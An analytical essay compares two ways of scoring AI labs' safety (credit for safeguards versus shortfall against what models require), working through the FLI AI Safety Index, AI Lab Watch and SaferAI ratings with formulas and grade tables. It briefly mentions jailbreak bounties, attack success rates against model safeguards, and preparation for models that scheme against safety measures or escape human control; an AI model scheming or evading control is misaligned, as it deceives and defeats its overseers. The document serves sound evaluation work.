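# Scoring AI labs on the safeguards they have built or on the safeguards their models require

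## Two ways to score a lab's safety

An AI safety rating is an outside organisation's judgement of how well a company that builds advanced AI models, known in the field as a lab, manages the dangers those models pose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known labs. Raters publish their verdicts as letter grades, percentages or ranks. They can give a lab credit for the safeguards it has built, such as tests, filters, policies and security, or they can work out how much protection its models require and score the lab by how far it falls short. The two methods can rank the same labs in opposite order.

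### Who rates the labs, and for whom

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), probably the rating with the widest press coverage. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, and none got better than a C+. SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies set out how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers those of twelve developers. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, tracks what labs do to avert catastrophe. Other groups, including Concordia AI, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, test the models themselves. Concordia AI's monitoring platform is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

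The Future of Life Institute wants to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. It also hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies that have commercial incentives to neglect safety. In the trade magazine eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to business customers as a question about vendor governance. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that its survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions, and he cited the number that now answer it. This evidence is weak, because Tegmark is an interested party and five of the nine companies replied, with xAI not responding after having done so before.

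These readers need different things from a grade. A firm choosing between two suppliers may only need to know which one takes more care. A legislator deciding whether to regulate the industry needs to know whether that care is enough, and a ranking doesn't show this because even the top lab could fall short.

### Safeguards and the risk they leave

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the word more narrowly, for technical interventions that stop users drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. Ratings of whole companies need a broader sense, in which a safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers risk. Such measures include training a model to refuse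 dangerous requests, filtering its output, guarding its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model), giving a risk officer the power to stop a release, and protecting employees who report a problem.

A lab can have safeguards and still be unsafe. Developers layer safeguards at training, at release and in monitoring afterwards, so that one can catch what another misses. Even so, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts.

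How much a safeguard matters depends on the risk the model would pose without it. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Exposure is the risk a lab's models would pose with no safeguards, given what the models can do and how the lab deploys them. Auditors usually call this inherent risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. If a lab offered such a model to everyone with no filter or monitoring, the exposure would be very large. A model that can barely write a working script poses little risk of this kind, even if its maker is careless.

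The exposure a model creates depends on how it is deployed as well as on what it can do. Exposure is lower when only fifty vetted researchers can use the model, higher when it is on a website open to anyone, and higher still when anyone can download the weights. A rater can treat a restriction on who may use a model as part of the deployment, which lowers exposure, or as a safeguard, which lowers the remaining risk. Either approach works, provided the rater does not count the restriction twice.

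Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Raters cannot find it by subtracting the effect of each safeguard, because safeguards overlap and a single attack may defeat several at once. Safety tests give a partial view of it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish the results of safety tests on a model both before and after they add mitigations, so that policymakers can regulate on better evidence. The earlier test bears on exposure and the later one on residual risk. Neither measures risk itself, because a test can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon but not how many people will ask for that help or what they would do with it.

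Labs have already agreed, on paper, that residual risk should decide whether a model is released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the companies' published policies, records that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that four more joined later. The commitments, reprinted in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, allow signatories to proceed with a model that reaches a danger threshold only if they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model.

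Most companies base their rules on a model's capabilities, which they can test before release, rather than on risk, which also depends on how other people act. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR compared twelve company policies and found that such thresholds were a common element. Governments took up the same idea at Seoul, where, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". These thresholds therefore concern the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and a model past the threshold may still be acceptable to release if it has stronger protection than its predecessors needed.

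### Credit for safeguards, or a charge for what is missing

An input-based score rises with the safeguards, policies and disclosures a lab has in place, whatever its models can do. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ = Σ wᵢcᵢ

The rater lists n safeguards. For each one, cᵢ is how fully the lab has put it in place, for example from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and wᵢ is the weight the rater gives it. A higher S is better. The terms describe only the lab's measures and how important the rater thinks they are, so a lab that releases a far more dangerous model and changes nothing else keeps the same score.

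A requirement-based score compares the safeguards in force with those the lab's deployed capabilities call for. Its basic form is a shortfall:

shortfall = max(0, R − C)

R is the level of protection the deployed models require and C is the level in force, and both must be measured on the same scale. A lower figure is better, and zero means the lab meets the requirement. The "max" keeps the figure from going negative, so a lab gets no extra credit for protection beyond what its models need. A more dangerous model raises R, and the shortfall grows unless C rises with it.

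RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker a lab can withstand. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman judged SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and the model might then spread widely. Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, and he called that adequate if true. He thus set R at SL3 and, taking Anthropic's word for C, found no shortfall. But he also wrote that assurance of safety would require SL5, though he did not think even a safety-focused company should adopt it alone. If R is SL5, a lab at SL3 is two levels short. R therefore depends partly on the models and partly on how much risk one decides to accept.

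Two hypothetical labs show how the two scores can differ. The first is a frontier lab with a large safety staff, outside testers, output filters, a long safety framework and well-guarded weights. Its models can give real help to someone planning a biological attack, and they can break into computer networks unaided. The second, a smaller lab, has no safety framework or outside testing and has done little beyond training its models to refuse the most obvious requests. But its models are weak, and a malicious user would get hardly more from them than from a search engine.

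The frontier lab easily wins on an input-based score because it has more of nearly everything on the list. But suppose that its filters stop casual misuse but can't stop a patient expert, and that models this capable need protection against patient experts. A requirement-based score would then put the smaller lab ahead, because the frontier lab has a shortfall and the smaller lab, whose models require very little, doesn't.

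The reversal is not inevitable. If the frontier lab closed its gap, both labs would have a shortfall of zero, and the score would not show that the frontier lab had done far more work. The smaller lab's good score is also a weak forecast. If the lab catches up with the frontier next year without changing its habits, its input-based score will stay the same while its shortfall jumps. Something similar happened across the industry in 2025. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored far higher than other models on dangerous capabilities but roughly the same on safety.

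An input-based score is useful for comparing how much labs do, and a requirement-based score for judging whether they do enough. Counting safeguards can reward activity that barely reduces the danger, while measuring shortfalls can give full marks to a careless company that has built nothing that needs safeguards. Measuring a shortfall also requires a value for R, which is hard to establish. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how they should strengthen as capabilities increase. A checklist is much easier to fill in, but even some people who grade labs want the harder measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute panel, complained in 2026 that companies had backed away from commitments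 to release systems only with safety measures "appropriate for their capability levels".

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, test both methods. Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the index penalises open releases such as its own, because the businesses that adopt them can build in the specific controls they need. The complaint has some merit against an input-based score, which counts the developer's own safeguards and leaves out whatever its customers add. Scoring the shortfall gives Mistral only limited help. R is lower if its models are less capable than the leaders'. But C includes only the protection in force, so a control that a customer could add doesn't count until the customer adds it, and a criminal who downloads the weights will not add it.

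### Harms, test results and published documents

Two other kinds of measure are easy to confuse with these. One is an outcome score, which counts harms or test results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, reports how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards in a single attempt. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably. Such results are much better evidence of C than a list of safeguards is, because they come from testing the safeguards. But they don't measure R, and a high break rate on a model that can't provide dangerous information may matter less than a low one on a model that could guide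 a user through a synthesis.

Concordia AI comes closer to a requirement-based score by considering each model's capability score alongside its safety score. It identifies the worst combinations on the market, meaning models for which no other is both more capable and less safe. But the method only compares models with each other and sets no minimum level of safety for a given capability, so some models would look good even if all of them were dangerously under-protected.

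Counts of actual harm have a different weakness, at least for catastrophes. If a lab's models have never helped anyone build a weapon, its safeguards may be excellent, or nobody may have tried yet. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it probably understates the harm AI already does because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

A disclosure score measures what a company publishes. One example is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which appeared in 2023 and 2024. Openness is valuable because outsiders can check only what they can see, but it does not itself protect anything. A lab could score well by publishing alarming test results in full, while a lab with superb security could score badly because it publishes little. In practice, disclosure and protection are hard to score separately because most raters work from public documents. The Future of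 Life Institute says that it cannot assess what companies spend on securing their model weights, since they rarely reveal it, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. An input-based score that rests on public evidence is therefore partly a disclosure score.

Real scorecards mix all these types. The same index has indicators for inputs (bug bounties and whistleblower protection), outcomes (benchmark results and the record of serious incidents) and disclosure (whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models). Another indicator covers whether companies turn their tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response. That is a step towards a requirement, though a company can have such thresholds and still fail to meet them. The index combines all of these into one letter grade per company, so a grade can rise because the company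 hired more testers, because its latest model refused more requests, or because it published a document it had kept private.

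## How the FLI AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch award marks

The Future of Life Institute's index and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch both grade whole companies, mostly giving credit for what a company does and publishes. The institute sends a file of evidence to a panel of experts and averages their grades. Stein-Perlman wrote the criteria, weighted them and scored the companies himself. Neither assesses how much protection each company's models require, though parts of both come close.

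### From a file of evidence to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for its Summer 2026 edition. It considered where they ranked on the Arena model leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it in for one more edition. Capability therefore helps decide which companies the reviewers grade, but it affects the grades much less.

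The institute's staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from the companies' own policies, research papers and system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. Much of the rest came from benchmark results and press investigations. The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Replying is one of the 37 indicators, so the other four companies lost credit as well as a chance to supply evidence.

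Seven outside experts received the file. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter for the whole domain rather than a mark for each indicator. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another cared more about bug bounties. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher for every company, but it is less clear why it would change the order of the companies.

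The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. It then averages twice, first across reviewers and then across domains:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6

Each D is the average of the reviewers' grades in one domain. Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four, so if reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, a safety frameworks indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

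| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
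| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The FLI AI Safety Index appears to round overall scores down when it converts them to letter grades. Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the index gives it a C in its tables but a C+ in one sentence of its text. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would have failed. The numerical scores are therefore a safer basis for comparison than the letters.

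Averaging also lets a high grade in one domain offset a low grade in another. All three leaders did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers preparations for future systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, so its overall grade would be a D+ if the weakest domain set it.

### What the 37 indicators reward

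The institute groups its indicators by subject. Regrouping them by what earns the credit gives a different picture.

| What earns credit | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: doing something, or having a measure in place | 21 | Testing for dangerous capabilities, bug bounties, watermarking, signing the EU code of practice |
| Disclosure: telling outsiders about it | 8 | Publishing system prompts, reporting incidents, explaining how tests draw out a model's abilities |
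| Outcome: results of tests, or a record of events | 6 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, major incidents, treatment of whistleblowers |
| Adequacy: whether protection matches the danger | 2 | Risk thresholds that trigger safeguards, strategy for existential safety |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the incident indicator covers a company's response as well as what went wrong, and the technical safety research indicator counts only work that the company publishes. But moving a few indicators would not change the overall balance, because more than three-quarters of the indicators reward activity or disclosure, both of which belong to an input-based score.

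The Future of Life Institute's indicator for bug bounties, for example, ignores how capable a company's models are. These bounties are payments to outsiders who find ways round a model's safeguards. The institute reports that Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many dangerous questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one for biological questions in GPT-5.5. xAI ran a bounty for ordinary security flaws but excluded the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The indicator is useful for judging how hard a company looks for weaknesses, but a company with a harmless model loses the same credit for having no bounty as a company whose model could help someone make a pathogen.

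A company can raise its grade just by signing a commitment or having a safety team. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, but they received some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams. On its website, the Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise their future scores with "relatively modest effort". Its first suggestion to all four is to publish a framework, which would be welcome but would raise their grades before it made any model safer.

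A lab that does little visible testing of its own can still have a model that refuses harmful requests well, at least on standard questions. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that tests resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and harmful requests, Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98 out of 1, the best of the eight companies with results. Z.ai came first on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies. Yet both companies got an F for risk assessment. Reviewers were wary of the benchmarks, and one described passing them as "basic functionality".

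One test in the file shows why outcomes need to be read alongside capability. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, checks whether models refuse expert-level virology questions that could help someone misuse a pathogen. On its scale, where lower is better, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.0 and Mistral Large 3 100. How dangerous a poor score is depends on how good the model's answers are. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities and put it in its "High" category, the level at which the company requires extra safeguards. Mistral reported no such tests, so the file doesn't show whether its worse score means greater danger.

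The two indicators on adequacy come closest to measuring a shortfall. One looks for risk indicators paired with control indicators. In the Future of Life Institute's formulation, when risk indicator X crosses threshold Y, control measure Z must follow. This is the logic of a requirement-based score, written as a rule for the company to adopt. SaferAI, whose criteria the institute borrowed for this domain, grades such rules in more detail. The reviewers found few precise rules. The institute reports that thresholds are rarely quantitative, and that xAI had some numerical thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions.

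Under the indicator on existential safety, a company's strategy should become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow and its timelines shorten. This is also a requirement, but it depends on what the company plans to build, and the companies all have roughly the same aim, so the standard is similar for all of them. No company came close to meeting it. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The three leaders still got higher marks than the rest because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers, so inputs decided who came first even though the panel judged every company against a demanding standard.

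### Where the grading scales mention risk

Reviewers were given written scales to keep their grades consistent, and two of these tie a grade to danger as well as effort. An A in risk assessment requires state-of-the-art testing and "no serious harm potential". A B goes with serious harms that are "well-controlled", a C with harms that are "mostly controlled", a D with "poorly controlled" and an F with "uncontrolled". The scale for current harms uses nearly the same words. These phrases describe residual risk, so a reviewer who took them literally would have to consider what a model could do and whether the safeguards were enough to contain it.

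Each step on the risk-assessment scale combines a condition about harm with a condition about assessment, and a lab can meet the two at different grades. A lab with a weak model and no tests meets the harm condition for an A and the assessment condition for an F, and the scale gives no rule for such a case. In practice, the missing tests seem to have decided the grade. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, and the Future of Life Institute explains that these companies offered little or nothing to assess. This is defensible, because nobody should take a company's word that its model is harmless if the company hasn't checked. But the F then means that the danger is unknown, and readers of the table will probably think it means the danger is high.

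The scale for safety frameworks does not consider harm. It gives an A for a comprehensive document with clear thresholds, mitigations and governance, and an F to a company with no credible framework. A company could therefore earn an A for a policy that its own safeguards fail to satisfy. The institute also says that its scales set absolute standards, with the same expectations for every company regardless of size or country. An absolute standard is better than marking on a curve because it can show that every company is falling short. However, it is a requirement-based standard only if it rises with what the models can do.

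Reviewers had some of the material for such a comparison. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, without mitigations, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that mitigations brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 needed protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the third tier of its safeguards. Such statements give a company's own view of R, the protection required, and sometimes of C, the protection in force. Independent evidence was much scarcer. No company had commissioned an outside review of its safety evaluations, and none had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, though Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version, Opus 4.6. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. They are among the best ways to find out how much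 protection a model needs, but they are one of 21 activities in the index.

The required level of protection also depends on which model is considered. The risk-assessment domain covers each company's flagship model, and for Anthropic the reviewers saw evidence on Opus 4.7. By then Anthropic had built a more capable model, Mythos Preview, and the US National Security Agency was using it. If the requirement is based on Opus 4.7, it will be too low for the company as a whole.

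The index's largest gap is in the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute cannot see what companies spend on it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their systems. These assessments are a poor substitute because they mainly test how well a model can break into other people's computers, which helps to establish R but gives no information about C. A model that is good at hacking is also more attractive to steal, so it requires more security, but the index does not measure how much it has.

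This is one missing item among many in an input-based score, and a reviewer can grade the rest, but it may undermine the whole result of a requirement-based score. Output filters, usage monitoring and account bans work only while the company controls the model, because someone who steals the weights can run it without them. A lab might therefore show no shortfall on any safeguard against misuse and still lose them all if its weights were stolen.

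Knowing how much a company spends wouldn't settle the question either, because a lab can spend heavily and still leave a gap in its security. A written standard wouldn't settle it. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for a "sound" mapping of capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. They were praising the company for writing down what its models would require, and the file does not show whether its defences had reached those levels.

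### AI Lab Watch's weighted checklist

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced that he had rebuilt AI Lab Watch from scratch. The scorecard collects actions that companies can take to reduce extreme risks and public information on how far each company has taken them. Its criteria fall into seven categories, and Stein-Perlman weighted both criteria and categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how informative the criteria are. The scores below are from July 2025, well before the institute's 2026 edition.

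| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
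| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Unlike the institute's panel, AI Lab Watch uses fixed weights that anyone can check, and the total is a plain weighted sum of the kind that defines an input-based score. For Anthropic:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27

Anthropic earned about 21 of its 27 points from risk assessment and safety research. It earned only about two and a half from the three categories that deal most directly with stopping harm (scheming, misuse and security), though they carry 45% of the weight. Anthropic came first mainly because it tested its models and published research. xAI got about three-quarters of its small total from sharing information.

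In his announcement, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and said that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they gave real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean and got no reply. On a checklist, 100% means that a company has done everything on the list, which makes it safe only if the list is complete and every item works. Stein-Perlman says on the site that his criteria are not exhaustive.

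Several of the categories concern preparation for future AI capabilities. AI Lab Watch asks companies to prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". It also asks them to prepare for models that scheme, pretending to share their developers' goals while working against safety measures. On security, companies should be ready to protect their weights and code by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations, the strongest class of attacker on RAND's scale.

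This wording brings capability into the scorecard in a limited way, because it marks every company against the same level of protection, the one that future models will need. A company with a low mark for security is therefore far from ready for what may be coming, but it may still have enough protection for its current models. Two companies with identical preparations get identical marks, even if one is a few months from building a dangerous model and the other is years away. This approach rewards early work, so it suits safeguards that take a long time to build, but it is less suited to showing which company is under-protected today.

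### Safeguards that a weak model may not need

In 2024, soon after the first version of AI Lab Watch appeared, a forum commenter challenged its deployment criteria. A lab could satisfy the first criterion by keeping its most powerful models private or behind an interface it controlled, or by naming a risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. But other criteria called for specific countermeasures, such as enforcing usage rules and checking customers' identities. The commenter objected that a developer cannot consistently impose these measures on people who have downloaded a model's weights, and that they weren't justified for the models of the time, which posed little risk.

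According to the commenter, a lab with an excellent policy for assessing risk should be free to release weights when the benefits outweigh the dangers. Under such a policy, the commenter thought, releasing a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B would be good. The scorecard's deployment criteria should therefore be conditional. A lab would earn the credit if it planned to introduce the safeguards once its models became powerful, and there was good reason to believe it would do so. The commenter also thought that any scorecard of this type would end up requiring particular countermeasures somewhat arbitrarily.

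Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He hadn't put much work into the point because he didn't think it would change any lab's score at the time. He suggested rewriting the criterion on identity checks so that a lab could pass either by already running the checks or by showing that it was prepared to introduce them at a stated threshold of capability or risk, provided the threshold was not too high. He added that even preparation might be too much to ask of some labs, and that his deployment criteria mostly worked badly for companies behind the frontier. He warned that covering every special case would make the scorecard harder to understand.

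His proposal turns an item on a checklist into a small requirement. Let K be the capability of a lab's deployed models and Tᵢ the threshold at which safeguard i becomes necessary. The credit cᵢ then follows these rules:

- If the safeguard is in force, cᵢ = 1.
- If K is below Tᵢ and the lab has a credible plan to introduce the safeguard in time, cᵢ = 1.
- Otherwise, cᵢ = 0.

Under the original criterion, a lab could earn credit only through the first rule. The second lets a lab with a weak model pass without building protection it doesn't yet need. Once K passes the threshold, a plan no longer earns credit and the lab must have the safeguard. The rater now has to measure K, choose Tᵢ and judge whether a plan is credible, each of which is harder than checking whether a lab verifies its customers' identities.

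The last of them troubled people in the thread, because a lab could collect points by promising to act later. On security, one commenter argued that a lab should have to demonstrate that its weights are secure, and that showing it could secure them would never be fully convincing. The most persuasive partial evidence would be a working server for running models that had withstood attacks by well-funded professionals.

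Security deserves this exception. A company can start checking customers' identities on the day it launches a stronger model, provided it has built and tested the system. Securing a whole organisation against skilled intruders takes much longer, and a company cannot recover weights once someone has copied them. The harm from starting late on security may therefore be permanent, whereas late identity checks may cause harm for only a few weeks. A sensible version of the proposal would accept credible plans for safeguards that a lab can switch on quickly and require the rest to be working already.

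### Does the index penalise open weights?

The same dispute returned in 2026, when Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It pointed to the controls its customers can add and said that independent scrutiny of open models acts as a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

One of the 37 indicators counts against open release. It covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. The Future of Life Institute recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the full weights of their frontier models with no tamper-resistant protection. Open release could also lower a company's marks on incident response, since the company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it can raise marks on user privacy, where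 companies get credit if customers can run a powerful model on their own machines.

The effect on Mistral's grade can't be large. Fine-tuning, incident response and privacy all belong to the domain on current harms, in which Mistral got an F. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If the institute had ignored everything to do with openness and raised Mistral to a C in this domain, level with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Mistral's overall score would have gone from 0.33 to at most about 0.66, which is still an F.

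Other open developers did better. Z.ai also releases its frontier weights, and its score of 0.88 put it fifth, ahead of xAI, which keeps its frontier weights closed. Nine companies are too few to isolate the effect of openness, and all three that release frontier weights finished in the bottom five. But Mistral's low marks have many other causes, all of which a company could fix and still publish its weights. Mistral came last on all four sets of safety benchmarks, and on AIR-Bench it scored 0.40, while the next-lowest company scored 0.77. It has no safety framework or public bug bounty, and the institute found no sign that outsiders had tested its flagship before release.

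Mistral would have a better argument if its models needed less protection than the leading labs' models. But it would have to show how capable they are, and the institute found no published tests of whether Mistral Large 3 could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Making the criteria conditional, as Stein-Perlman proposed, wouldn't help Mistral either, because it signed the Seoul commitments but has not published any danger thresholds of its own.

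## How SaferAI scores published safety frameworks

SaferAI grades what companies promise in writing. The 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. It left out test results, research papers and system cards, which earn companies much of their credit from the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch (2025).

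SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents. The team later narrowed the scope to safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones, and partly because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers nobody has listed in advance. If a company's framework leaves out such a practice, outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it.

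California's SB 53 also gives frameworks some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million for each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is hard to violate, so a rating that examines the wording closely has practical value.

SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had none, so they don't appear in the ranking, while Cohere, a Canadian developer that published one, comes last.

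### From a checklist to a percentage

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it works out the ways they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
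- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against models escaping human control, and checks that all of these still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Each criterion has a short checklist, and the raters give a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

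SaferAI gives firm commitments higher scores than discretionary ones. A company that says it "may" do something can do nothing and still keep its word. Google DeepMind promised that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In a later version of its framework, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI marked it down. Companies have a fair reason to hedge, though, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models.

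Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked every mark for consistency. SaferAI published all 780 marks, one for each company on each criterion, with the passages and reasoning behind each one. Readers can therefore dispute a particular mark, which they can't do with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

One criterion, for example, covers risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a company must state its tolerance for every type of risk it covers, either in words or as a figure, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. Meta got 75%, the highest mark, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI got 50% because it set a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse but gave none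 for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred only to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and didn't define the phrase.

This is one of three equally weighted criteria on defining a tolerance. Together they supply 80% of the marks for setting a tolerance. That topic makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, and the dimension is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the overall score is therefore:

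0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 0.023

A perfect mark would add 2.3 percentage points. Meta's 75% added about 1.75 points and Google DeepMind's 10% about 0.2.

The other two criteria in the group require numbers. For full marks on the stricter one, a company would have to combine probability and severity, for example by accepting less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored zero on it.

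### No company above 34%

No company reached half marks in any dimension, as the scores from Stelling and colleagues show.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
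| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
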